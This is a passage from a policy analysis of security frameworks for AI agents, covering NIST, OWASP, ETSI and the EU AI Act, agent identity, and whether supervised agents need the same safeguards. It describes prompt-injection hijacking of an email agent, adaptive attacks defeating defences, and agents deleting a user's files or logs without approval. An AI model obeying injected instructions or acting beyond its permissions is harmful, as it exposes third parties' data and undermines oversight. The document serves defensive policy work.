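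*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (December 2025) found that coverage of agents was limited in both OWASP's list for language models and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the non-profit MITRE. OWASP released a separate list for agents that same month. Its first entry is "agent goal hijack", and later ones include poisoned memory, abuse of an agent's identity, and failures that spread between agents. The entry on tool misuse covers agents that use a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within their privileges.

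European documents also mostly start from attacks. EN 304 223, a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), covers threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. Its examples include poisoned data, poisoned models and inputs that cause a model to make a mistake. The last example describes prompt injection well enough, though the Act doesn't name it. Beyond attacks, the Act requires these systems to cope with errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems.

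David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has the narrowest subject, covering only prompt injection. A designer can learn more about why the attack works from his description of the model as a confusable deputy than from any of the longer lists.

### Harm by an agent that nobody compromised

In its March 2026 reply to NIST, Anthropic objected that NIST's frameworks assume harm comes either from an outside attacker or from a person who deliberately misuses the system, and that they have no category for an agent that works properly, stays within its permissions and still does damage. Its examples were a mistaken deletion, a calendar message and a salary calculation.

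Anthropic found that agents fall outside the scope of several documents, though each document's limits were reasonable for its own purpose. The attack taxonomy leaves out failures caused by design flaws. NIST's draft on misuse, AI 800-1, excludes accidents in a footnote. NIST's guide to secure development, SP 800-218A, covers only the stages before deployment.

The claim is slightly too strong, since the Generative AI Profile includes false output and over-reliance. But those harms occur when a person believes the system, and the profile has no obvious category for an agent that acts on its own interpretation of a request.

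Anthropic also objected to the definition of a cybersecurity incident that NIST takes from federal law. NIST, NSA and CISA quote it in full, and it has two alternatives:

1. An event endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority".
2. An event violates, or threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

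Anthropic's argument addresses the first alternative. The user gave the agent access to the calendar, so the agent arguably had authority to edit an invitation. The agent could read every document used in the salary calculation, so no one had to bypass access controls.

The second alternative covers more than the objection implies, because a company can bring many such accidents within the existing definition by writing down what its agents may not do. If Maria's employer prohibits agents from contacting other people without permission, the calendar message violates that policy, whatever access the agent had. A policy against working out colleagues' pay would cover the salary case.

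The deleted emails are the hard case. Their loss affects the availability of information, which meets that part of the first test, but Maria authorised the deletion, and no sensible policy forbids an agent to delete email when its user asks. Anthropic is right that the definition handles this badly. According to a summary of the replies in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Microsoft also told NIST that the agency's incident definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

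NIST had already partly recognised the problem in its January 2026 request for comments, to which Anthropic was replying. The request set out three classes of risk: attacks during training or use, including indirect prompt injection; models with backdoors, which are deliberately planted hidden behaviours; and uncompromised models that still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability.

That third class comes close to what Anthropic wanted, but the examples differ. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) mentions models with misaligned objectives and "specification gaming", in which a model meets its goal as literally stated but defeats the purpose. Anthropic's agents had the right goal but pursued it in a way the user hadn't meant to allow.

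Later documents address more of the objection. The October 2026 key practices put uninstructed actions in their own category, called control incidents, but the definition still depends on limits the operator has set. NIST has also listed an update to its general incident guide as future work. The draft attack taxonomy is unlikely to fill the gap because it is about attacks.

NIST now has a name for much of what Anthropic said was missing. It uses the name in voluntary practices written mainly for companies that train and test advanced models, but has not yet added it to the guide that Maria's employer would use after an accident.

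### Three groups of controls

In the January request, NIST divided possible measures into three groups. Model-level controls make the model more resistant to injection. System-level controls include the wording of the agent's instructions, limits on its data and tools, and continuous monitoring. Human oversight controls include approval of consequential actions, management of sensitive and untrusted data, and permissions for network access.

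The last group is odd because a person may decide which websites an agent can reach, but software enforces the decision. A company that counted its network rules as human oversight could report a good deal of oversight even if nobody was watching the agent. Who or what enforces a limit matters more than who chose it when judging how well the measure will hold up.

NIST also restricted the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excluded chatbots and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering, unless the system also acts autonomously. This keeps the subject manageable, but EchoLeak doesn't fit the scope well, because Copilot leaked data through its answer without doing anything that people would recognise as an autonomous action. A company that applied NIST's scope too literally might decide that its question-answering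 assistant didn't need the protections meant for agents.

More than 930 organisations and individuals replied to the request for information, Cybersecurity Dive reported in March. The Technology Policy Institute counts over 80 of the replies as substantive. In May, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to promote standards, offer guidance on implementation and help organisations share information.

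The Technology Policy Institute found broad support for defences enforced outside the model. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and the security companies Elastic and CrowdStrike all argued for at least one layer of fixed software rules. Others cited adaptive attacks that had beaten defences more than 90% of the time, and concluded that expecting a model to refuse should not count as a control.

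This agreement shows what the industry would accept, but it is weaker evidence of what works. Some respondents sell the products they recommended. The identity company Okta, for example, asked NIST to treat agents as "first-class digital identities". The case for outside enforcement rests on the tests and design arguments, which many respondents were repeating.

The software trade group BSA told NIST that agents are hard to control with fixed rules, because they switch between tools and don't behave the same way every time. This warning applies to rules that prescribe an agent's steps, since nobody can list in advance every step Maria's agent may need to take to plan a trip. Systems that prescribed the steps lost a good deal of utility in tests. The warning is compatible with the demand for fixed software rules, which concerns limits on specific actions, such as a list of the addresses to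 which the agent may send a payroll file. That limit works however unpredictably the agent arrives at the send tool.

In one of the more specific replies, Cognition, which makes a programming agent, asked NIST to recommend virtual machines over containers as sandboxes. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, the central part of the operating system, while containers share the kernel of the computer they run on, so a flaw in that kernel could let an agent escape the sandbox.

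Researchers at Princeton argued that agents in critical infrastructure need to be between 99.9% and 99.999% reliable. An agent that performs 1,000 tasks a day would fail about once a day at 99.9% and about once every 100 days at 99.999%. To show the higher figure with 95% confidence, testers would need to see the agent complete about 300,000 independent tasks without a failure.

A few replies treated the problem mainly as one of national security. FDD's *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, compares prompt injection with "reflexive control", a Cold War technique of tricking opponents into acting against their own interests while believing they are serving them. The comparison fits the mechanism well but adds little to the choice of defence, since a rule about recipients works the same way against a foreign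 intelligence service as against an amateur, though the service will look much harder for gaps.

### Adapting an old catalogue

Most respondents wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than write a separate one for agents. The Technology Policy Institute calls this the most common position and lists Amazon, Microsoft and several trade groups among its supporters. They prefer it because a company that already reports to auditors under one framework would rather add to that framework than start again with a new one.

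NIST addresses this mainly through control overlays, which select controls from its general security catalogue, SP 800-53, and adapt them to one kind of system. The catalogue contains hundreds of controls for ordinary information systems, and many of them already fit agents. For example, the control on least privilege covers both users and programs acting on their behalf. Another control governs the flow of information within and between systems, which is the older idea behind CaMeL and FIDES.

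The catalogue lacks detail on how its controls apply to agents. The least-privilege control limits a program to the access that its assigned task requires. An engineer can write down what access a payroll program needs, but for an agent with the task "deal with my inbox", somebody has to decide whether the task includes opening attachments, replying to strangers or searching the company's files. An overlay could settle such questions once for many organisations, or at least list them as decisions each organisation has to make.

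NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. Progress has been slow. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of one overlay in January 2026, but the outline covers predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast) rather than agents. As of 20 October 2026, the main update on the project's page was the change of name.

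The overlays will also focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they should be most useful against injection, theft and tampering. If NIST keeps that focus, they may not address harms such as an agent signing an unwanted contract, which may cause a serious loss without clearly breaching any of the three.

### Giving agents an identity

NIST's other practical project starts from a simpler problem, which arises when an agent uses a person's login. If Maria's agent logs in with her password and sends the payroll file, the mail server records that Maria sent it. Her employer can't tell the agent's actions from hers, or cut off the agent without also locking her out.

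Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose to apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products. It identifies five areas of work:

- telling agents apart from people
- controlling what each agent may do
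- linking each agent to the person who delegated the task
- recording the agent's actions under its own identity
- tracking where its prompts and data came from

Much of this could use OAuth, a standard that already lets people connect one online service to another. Maria approves a request, and the mail service issues the agent a token that may allow it to read messages but not send them. If something goes wrong, the employer cancels the token without changing Maria's password. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, already uses OAuth for this purpose.

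The mail service can't use a token to check whether the agent is still doing what Maria asked. After a successful injection, the agent presents the same valid token as before, so the service treats the request as authorised. Identity controls help limit the damage, because a token that doesn't permit sending messages can't be used to send the payroll, and they help with the investigation afterwards. The last of the five areas, recording where data came from, could do more, since CaMeL uses such records to block a false address.

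In the paper, Booth and colleagues ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. They also ask who should be allowed to see an answer an agent has assembled from several sources, which is the problem in Anthropic's salary example. They ask separately how to prevent injections and how to limit the impact of those that succeed. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that over 600 formal responses came in.

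According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre has published a summary of the comments it received and now takes feedback continuously. In late October, some of the project's staff published a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). According to the concept paper, the final product will be a practice guide with worked examples, but it is not yet available to companies that need one.

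The project's first phase covers agents inside a company and leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it won't help the victim of someone else's agent find out whose it was. Anthropic wants agents to identify themselves on the open web too, but warns that if websites or the companies that carry their traffic block or charge every agent that does so, they will shut out honest developers and let dishonest ones through. Anthropic operates such agents and would rather not pay the fees, but any developer would have an incentive to hide an agent's identity under those conditions.

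### The measures in other documents

OWASP writes its lists for developers. To limit excessive agency, it recommends removing tools the agent doesn't need and replacing open-ended tools with narrow ones. For example, an agent that has to save a file should have a tool for saving files rather than one that can run any command. Maria's agent could have a tool that drafts replies instead of one that sends messages.

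OWASP is also developing a way to score the severity of risks in agents, which it calls a "living framework" that will change as new threats appear. Such a score could be useful because the ordinary method leaves room for disagreement about how severe a flaw in an AI assistant is. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database, for example, scored EchoLeak quite differently. A new method will help only if different assessors reach similar scores with it.

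ETSI's standard has thirteen principles covering a system's whole life, from design to disposal. They include assessing threats, securing the supply chain, testing, monitoring the system's behaviour and issuing updates. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is less technical. It describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, and check and improve its own procedures. A company could follow this standard and still give an agent all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, as long as it had assessed the risk and somebody had accepted it.

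The standard is meant to assess management, so a certificate is little evidence of whether the attack in the stranger's email would work. A buyer who wants to know that has to ask for the results of test attacks on the product.

The documents also differ in how much they rely on the model. David C advises assuming that it will remain confusable and limiting what it can do. NIST's request lists the instruction hierarchy, least privilege and designs that use trusted models, without ranking them. None of the documents resolves the dispute between training and enforcement. Most bodies recommend some of everything, which leaves a company with a limited budget to set its own priorities.

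### Who must comply

Almost nobody has to follow these documents because of the documents themselves.

| Document | What it counts as the risk | Main measures | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Twelve risks, including injection, false output and over-reliance | Suggested actions for managing each risk | Nobody |
| NIST attack taxonomy and its draft successor | Attacks | Mitigations for types of attack | Nobody |
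| NIST overlays for agents (planned) | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Controls from SP 800-53 | Nobody yet |
| OWASP lists | Common weaknesses, including too much access | Design advice for developers | Nobody |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Threats to AI systems across their life | Thirteen principles | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risks that the organisation identifies | A management system | Organisations that want a certificate |
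| NCSC article | Prompt injection | Lower the chance of success and limit the harm | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Attacks, errors and faults in high-risk systems | Cybersecurity and robustness suited to the risk | Mainly the providers of those systems |

In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on agents, and this guidance is also advisory.

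Federal agencies must use NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue for most of their systems, although NIST isn't a regulator. An agency that deploys an AI agent must therefore already apply least privilege to it, even if the overlay is unfinished. Private companies can take on similar duties by contract. If Maria's employer required its supplier to follow ETSI's standard, for example, the supplier would breach the contract by not following it.

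Voluntary guidance can also become a standard for judging whether companies meet their existing duties. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked NIST for voluntary guidance partly because it would help their members comply with the law. Banks already have to manage the risks of their technology, and a bank that ignored well-known guidance on agents would find it harder to convince an examiner that it was managing those risks.

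The AI Act applies directly, but its cybersecurity duties for high-risk systems, which the EU is phasing in, depend on what a system is for. Software that filters job applications counts as high-risk, so the provider of the recruiter's scoring system in David C's example would have to deal with hidden lines in CVs. An assistant that summarises Maria's email would normally not count, even though it can send the payroll to a stranger, because the Act classifies systems by how their decisions affect people's lives and rights, not by their access to private files.

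The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models adequately. This requirement mainly guards against theft and tampering, and a model protected from both can still follow instructions planted in an email.

### The dispute over binding rules

Most companies and trade groups that replied to NIST opposed detailed requirements. TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned that premature mandates "could freeze security approaches in place" before the field knows which are best. Anthropic similarly argues that a rule written for a programming agent may make no sense for a browser agent, and that a rule broad enough for both may be too vague to be useful.

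The recent history of defences supports the case against mandating specific ones. In 2024, a regulator might reasonably have required delimiters around untrusted text or a classifier in front of the model. Adaptive attacks later broke defences of both kinds, but companies would still have been legally required to pay for them. Small developers would have suffered most. ACT, which represents app makers, asked NIST not to assume that every company has the resources of a large one.

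A one-off approval would also become outdated. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, related to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it says supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Requiring a new approval before every update would hinder that updating.

The argument for rules begins with incentives, because the people who choose an agent often aren't the ones harmed when it fails. If an agent connected to a mailbox leaks a company's payroll, the employees whose salaries are exposed had no part in the decision to connect it. They can't negotiate with the agent's supplier, and they may never learn what happened. *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers, asks NIST to create incentives for companies to build security in from the start. It doesn't call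 for mandates, but its request assumes that present incentives aren't enough.

Anthropic's filing contains evidence for both sides. Anthropic writes that market incentives broadly favor better security, because large companies and regulated industries won't use agents for sensitive work without it. Later it writes that in the market for tools that connect to agents, the incentive structure "rewards shipping fast and connecting broadly". Both can be true, because a bank can demand test results and refuse to buy without them, while someone who adds a free tool to a personal agent has neither the knowledge nor the bargaining power to do the same.

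Mallah's observation that companies seriously underuse narrow permissions and audit logs supports the same conclusion. These measures need no further research, so if companies still leave them out, more voluntary guidance may not change much.

TechNet's preferred model is aviation, where regulators set outcomes and left manufacturers free to choose designs. It is a good example, but it supports binding rules rather than voluntary guidance, because aviation safety standards are law and an aircraft that fails to meet them can't carry passengers. A similar rule for agents could set a maximum rate of successful attacks without requiring any particular defence.

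Such a rule needs a reliable way to measure the result, and none exists for agents. Anthropic says there is no agreed method for measuring how much agent security has improved. It wants government to help build one and would accept measurement expectations in regulation "where appropriate". An official test would have the same problems as existing tests, and a company that knew its contents could train its agent to pass it.

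Anthropic also suggests that NIST focus on measuring models and classifiers, because products vary too much and change too fast. This would be easier, but it is in tension with Anthropic's view that the harness and the environment determine how much damage a failure does. A buyer could be reassured by a model's good score even though their agent has access to everything. Anthropic's call for tests under realistic conditions would help address this problem, though it admits that each such test now takes special engineering work.

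Inspectors can verify some requirements without measuring how often attacks succeed. They can check whether an agent has its own credentials, whether the company can cancel them, whether a log exists and whether the agent can send data to any address. These requirements would have remained useful despite the failures of the past two years, because none of them depends on a particular model or method of detecting attacks. They would help after an accident as well as after an attack.

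Rules requiring basic limits and records would have drawbacks. Logs hold private material, and a rule about outgoing connections that suits a bank could make a research assistant useless. A sensible version would apply to agents that handle other people's sensitive data or can do lasting harm, and would exempt hobbyists and sandboxed experiments. The companies' objection that the field is immature is convincing for rules that specify how a model should resist injection. It is much less convincing for basic limits and records, because companies mostly know how to implement them already.

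## Should the measures apply to agents under direct human supervision?

A rule that exempts sandboxed experiments could also exempt agents that a person directly supervises. An employer that already has someone supervising an agent might reasonably ask why it should also pay for filters, network limits and logs. NIST, the EU and the main joint guidance on agents do not exempt supervised agents, although some of NIST's wording seems to leave them out.

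### How the documents treat supervision

NIST's January 2026 request for comments left out chatbots and retrieval systems that are "not orchestrated to act autonomously". This doesn't exclude supervised agents, because an agent can act autonomously while a person watches it. NIST wrote that agents "can be deployed with little to no human oversight", which describes a possibility rather than a condition for being an agent. It also asked about approvals for consequential actions, which would make little sense if agents with an approver were out of scope.

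The planned control overlays come closer to excluding supervised agents, though the examples in NIST's concept paper suggest that these agents are covered. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes both single agents and groups of agents as operating with "limited human supervision". NIST doesn't define "limited", so a literal reader could conclude that the overlays don't apply when someone approves every action. But the concept paper's examples are products that people often watch closely. According to the trade publication DHInsights, the single-agent overlay is for products such as enterprise copilots and coding assistants, and ExecutiveGov mentions a copilot that creates calendar entries. NIST hasn't published the text of either overlay, so nobody can check yet whether any control depends on supervision.

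The October key practices use the same phrase to describe their main audience. However, NIST, NSA and CISA count a breach of certain limits as a control incident, and these include limits meant "to ensure human oversight". Because Maria was supervising the agent, it could therefore cause a control incident by finding a way around her approval.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes agents as intended to work "without continuous human intervention". But it recommends live monitoring, the ability to interrupt a task and mandatory approval for high-impact actions as part of a layered defence. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and makes no exception for supervised agents.

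In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly advised individuals both to restrict what an agent can access and to have a person review, approve and monitor its actions. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, which sets expectations for Australian government agencies, suggests that a person observe an autonomous system and intervene when needed. The addendum extends the Digital Transformation Agency's general AI standard, so human oversight adds to the other requirements.

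The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight should address risks "in particular where such risks persist despite" the Act's other requirements, so a company can't skip the cybersecurity requirements by appointing a supervisor. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

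Agencies limit a document's scope to keep it manageable or because another document covers the rest, so the exclusion of supervised agents from NIST's request doesn't show that they are safe. The request also excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, which are clearly harmful. Whether supervised agents need the same measures has to be decided on other grounds.

### Fewer measures, because a person is already the control

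If Maria's agent can only read an email and draft a reply, and she reads each draft before sending it herself, the agent works much like a chatbot. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, point out that people have to read a chatbot's output to get any value from it, so they oversee it by using it. If the stranger's email produces a draft full of salary figures, Maria will probably notice and delete it. Software that tracks the source of every word would cost her employer money and prevent little harm.

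Extra layers can also make the agent less useful, as tests of FIDES showed. An employer that already pays Maria to check the work may not want to pay for a second check that blocks legitimate tasks.

Some measures can weaken human supervision, because a filter's false alarms use up attention that the supervisor needs for approval prompts. This is a problem only with measures that interrupt the supervisor. A network limit that silently blocks unknown destinations takes none of her time until it blocks something she wants.

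Anthropic partly supports this position. It told NIST that an agent can operate more freely inside tight boundaries, while a more open environment "leans harder on per-action approval", so approval and containment can partly substitute for each other. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the trade group TechNet told NIST that an agent's risk depends partly on how much autonomy it has. This implies that a closely supervised agent presents less risk.

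Neither Anthropic nor TechNet appears to want a full exemption for supervised agents. Anthropic wants an execution environment in which even a compromised agent can't do catastrophic damage. The Technology Policy Institute doesn't list a call for exemption among its main takeaways from the more substantive replies to NIST. With so many replies, somebody may have asked for one, but the position isn't prominent.

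The drafting example is convincing partly because supervision isn't the only protection. Maria's employer has also applied least privilege by giving the agent no send tool. With a send tool and access to the company's files, the agent could do harm in a step she never sees. Supervision could replace more of the other measures if she approved every step, but she would then lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

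### The same measures, because the supervisor may miss the attack

Maria may never see the text that hijacks her agent, and the harmful step may not need her approval. Even when the agent does ask, it may show her too little of what it is doing. Hayum and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describe an agent that carries out 50 actions and presents three for approval, which they call an "illusion of oversight". If each action were equally likely to be the harmful one, Maria would have a 6% chance of being asked about it.

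The agent may also misjudge when to ask for approval. Hayum and colleagues mention one that misunderstood an instruction and deleted everything on a user's hard drive without approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want designers or operators to decide when an agent needs approval. If the agent decided, the supervision would depend on the model being supervised.

Sometimes the supervisor is the attacker. The agencies describe an agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to change files. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the employee isn't in the privileged group. Asking the employee for approval would be useless because the employee would give it. The agencies recommend quarantining requests to delete logs until a person approves them, and that person would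 have to be someone other than the employee.

Supervision is also hard to verify. The harness can record that Maria has approval prompts switched on, but it can't detect whether she is reading them. She may supervise carefully in the morning and switch the prompts off after lunch. If her employer had left out the other protections because she was supervising, the agent would run all afternoon with neither supervision nor those protections.

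An attack can also take effect after supervision ends. Suppose the stranger's email causes the agent to save a false note in its memory while Maria is watching. Saving a note may not need approval, and the note has no effect until the agent uses it during an overnight task. Exempting the supervised session from memory protections would therefore make the overnight task less safe.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners come closest to this position, since they recommend both restricted access and human approval. But they don't insist on identical measures for every agent. They advise organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly.

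Supervised agents should apply the same measures more flexibly, because a supervisor can approve exceptions. For example, a supervised agent can keep the rule about recipients but let Maria make an exception once she has confirmed Bob's new address with him. An unsupervised agent could not send the message.

### Requirements based on access and stakes

Anthropic says safeguards should depend mainly on what the agent can reach. An agent confined to a folder for temporary files needs less protection than one that can change live systems or connect to outside networks. Hayum and colleagues similarly argue that two agents using the same model can present very different risks. They list ten factors that matter, including human checkpoints, the agent's permissions, its isolation, its memory and whether its actions can be reversed.

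*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also argues that the possible damage grows with the trust and permissions a user grants. Its principles include both restricting an agent's scope and having people oversee it.

Access can matter more than supervision, as a simple calculation shows. If a supervisor stops a share s of hijacked actions, and each one that succeeds causes a loss H, the expected loss per hijacked action is (1 − s) × H.

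Suppose one agent works unsupervised in a scratch directory, where a hijacked action costs $200. Another agent can send out the payroll, where a hijacked action would cost $200,000, but its supervisor stops 90% of hijacked actions. The expected loss per hijacked action is $200 for the unsupervised agent and $20,000 for the supervised one. The supervisor would have to stop 99.9% of hijacked actions to make the losses equal. Taking away the agent's access to the payroll would remove that risk without depending on the supervisor's attention.

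The Technology Policy Institute reports that ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta told NIST they want people to oversee consequential actions. Docusign's example is an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint. This is a good reason to add a supervisor when the stakes are high, but it doesn't justify removing other protections once the supervisor is in place.

The main risk of basing requirements on several factors is that companies will give themselves too much credit for supervision. A company could write "human in the loop" on its risk assessment and mean only that someone clicks through approval prompts. Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026), in *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information*, ask NIST to turn the phrase into specific, testable practices for agents that write code, including defined roles, points where a person must review the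 work, and criteria for adequate oversight.

One way to test a supervisor is to insert harmless fake attacks into the approval prompts and count how many the supervisor refuses. Airports test X-ray operators similarly, by adding images of weapons to scans of ordinary bags. If Maria refused only two of 20 fake attacks, her supervision would give her employer little reason to relax any of the measures.

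Basing requirements on access and stakes is the most convincing of the three answers, provided that supervision counts only for actions the supervisor sees and can judge. The harness can enforce part of this, for example by automatically restricting the send tool to known recipients if Maria switches off approval prompts. Meta's Rule of Two already treats supervision as one factor, requiring it when an agent combines untrusted content, sensitive access and the power to act.

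### What each measure still adds

The table applies this reasoning to the main kinds of measure. "Adds" means the measure prevents or repairs some harm the supervisor would miss. "Needed" means the supervision, if there is any, can't do that job without the measure. The entries are judgements based on how each measure works, since no experiment has compared all these combinations.

| Measure | Person approves each action | Person approves the plan | Person watches live | Person reviews afterwards | Nobody supervises |
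|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against injection | Adds: fewer harmful requests reach the person | Adds: attacks may arrive after approval | Adds: the person may miss an attack | Needed | Needed |
| Input filters | Adds, but false alarms can distract | Adds | Adds, but false alarms can distract | Adds | Adds |
| Limits on access and network connections | Adds: covers steps without a prompt | Needed | Adds: acts faster than a person | Needed | Needed |
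| Data labels and rules for tool calls | Adds: can show where an address came from | Needed: holds the agent to the plan | Adds | Needed | Needed |
| Further approval prompts | Redundant for the same action | Adds for steps outside the plan | Adds for irreversible steps | Adds: allows refusal before the harm | Useless: software has to block the action |
| Rollback | Adds: corrects mistaken approvals | Adds | Adds: the person may react too late | Needed | Adds once somebody notices |
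| Logs and a response plan | Adds | Adds | Adds | Needed: the reviewer relies on them | Needed |

Under direct human supervision, only further approval prompts become clearly redundant. If a supervisor has just read and approved a message, asking her about it again gives her no new information. Input filters may add little if she reads everything the agent produces and the agent can't act without her. The other measures still help because they cover steps she doesn't see, act faster than she does, or repair her mistakes.

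Approval of a plan leaves the largest gap, because it protects Maria only if other measures hold the agent to what she approved.

Speed is often the problem with supervising an agent live. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent's work can outpace human monitoring. If an agent sends a file one second after finding it, the supervisor has one second to stop it. A delay before sending would give the supervisor more time, and a limit on recipients would work even if the supervisor were away.

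Human review can also be the redundant check. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, it added almost nothing beyond the classifier. A company should therefore check which harms its human supervisor catches before deciding which measures supervision can replace.

### A hundred hijacked actions

Suppose injections cause Maria's agent to attempt 100 harmful actions. Of these, 40 need no approval, perhaps because they only open web pages. She sees the other 60 and stops 70% of them, which is 42. The 18 she allows and the 40 she never sees all succeed, for a total of 58.

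Now add a network rule that blocks 80% of whatever gets past her. It blocks about 46 of the 58, leaving about 12. If u is the share of actions that need no approval, r the share of the remaining actions that the reviewer stops and b the share that the network rule blocks, the share that succeeds is:

[u + (1 − u)(1 − r)] × (1 − b)

This formula assumes that the two checks work independently, so that the rule is just as likely to block an action Maria missed as one she would have stopped. The result can be quite different if they tend to catch the same actions:

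| Checks | Actions that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Maria alone | 58 |
| Network rule alone | 20 |
| Both, working independently | About 12 |
| Both, if the rule can block 80 actions, including all 42 that Maria would stop | 20 |
| Both, if the rule can block only actions that Maria would stop | 58 |

In the second-to-last case, the rule makes Maria's review redundant because she stops nothing that it would have missed. The rule still helps her employer a lot, reducing the number of successful actions from 58 to 20. In the last case, the rule is redundant, and the employer has paid for a second check that stops no additional attacks.

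The two checks are likely to catch the same messages when both look for the same sign. Maria may refuse a message because the address is strange, and a list of approved addresses would block it for the same reason. Both would let through a message that sends the wrong data to the usual auditor. A rule based on who may read the data would catch some of these messages because it uses different information.

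Article 14 of the EU AI Act similarly requires separate checks for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check would add little if that person merely confirmed the first person's answer. A second supervisor of an agent would also add little if both supervisors relied on the same misleading summary from the agent.

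The calculation also shows the limits of better supervision. Even if Maria stopped all 60 actions she saw, the other 40 would succeed without the network rule. An independent network rule would reduce that number to eight.

If Maria stopped only 13.6% of the actions she saw, the refusal rate in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, about 92 would succeed without the rule and 18 with it. The rule would also make the result depend much less on how well she reviews, because it would cut the difference between a good reviewer and a poor one from about 34 successful actions to seven.

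These numbers are invented, and a real network rule might do much worse than 80%. It wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong files, for example. But whatever the precise numbers are, a reviewer can't stop actions that never reach her.

### Who is responsible for an approved action?

Suppose Maria approves an agent's message that turns out to contain the payroll. Responsibility for the harm may not be hers alone, even though she made the last decision before it. Her employer chose the agent and gave it access to the payroll, and the supplier decided what the approval prompt would show.

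The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for security among developers, deployers, tool providers, outside services and users. This division sensibly reflects what each party can do, but sharing responsibility can easily mean that nobody pays for the damage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to set out in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risks. They warn that when several agents complete a task together, it may be hard to tell which component or design choice caused an error.

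The AI Act assigns some duties before anything goes wrong. The provider of a high-risk system must enable supervisors to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The company that uses the system must ensure that its supervisors have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as *EU AI Act human oversight* explains. These duties won't cover most email assistants, but they are a good basis for judging responsibility in other cases.

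Maria bears some responsibility if the approval prompt clearly showed the payroll and an unknown address, and she had time to read it and authority to refuse. If the prompt showed only a harmless file name, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the prompt. If the agent leaked the data in a step that needed no approval, her approval of a later step is irrelevant. Her employer is responsible if it gave her 300 prompts a day and complained whenever she took too long.

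A log entry that reads "approved by Maria, 10:42" makes Maria look responsible without showing whether she had a real choice. So that investigators can judge this afterwards, the harness should also save the contents of the approval prompt, how long it was on her screen and the agent's earlier steps.

The rules for assigning blame also affect how companies design their agents. If an approval automatically shifts blame to the user, the supplier has a reason to ask for approval as often as possible, even though frequent prompts make people less careful. But users have less reason to read the prompts if their approval never makes them responsible. It makes more sense to hold each party responsible for what it could realistically have prevented. For example, the supplier should answer for misleading prompts, and the employer for giving the agent access it didn't need.

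NIST's wording could matter in such disputes even though its guidance is voluntary. The Technology Policy Institute expects a published NIST standard to become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and expects government buyers and insurers to use it too. A company could then cite the phrase "limited human supervision" to argue that the standard didn't apply because Maria was watching. NIST could prevent this by stating what changes under supervision and which controls remain necessary.

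### People who never agreed to the risk

When the payroll leaks, the employees whose salaries it contains suffer much of the harm. They didn't choose the agent or appoint Maria to supervise it, so her approval doesn't mean they consented. NIST recognised part of this problem when it asked about agents' interactions with people who are not using them directly. The reporting channels in the October key practices help outsiders only after something has gone wrong.

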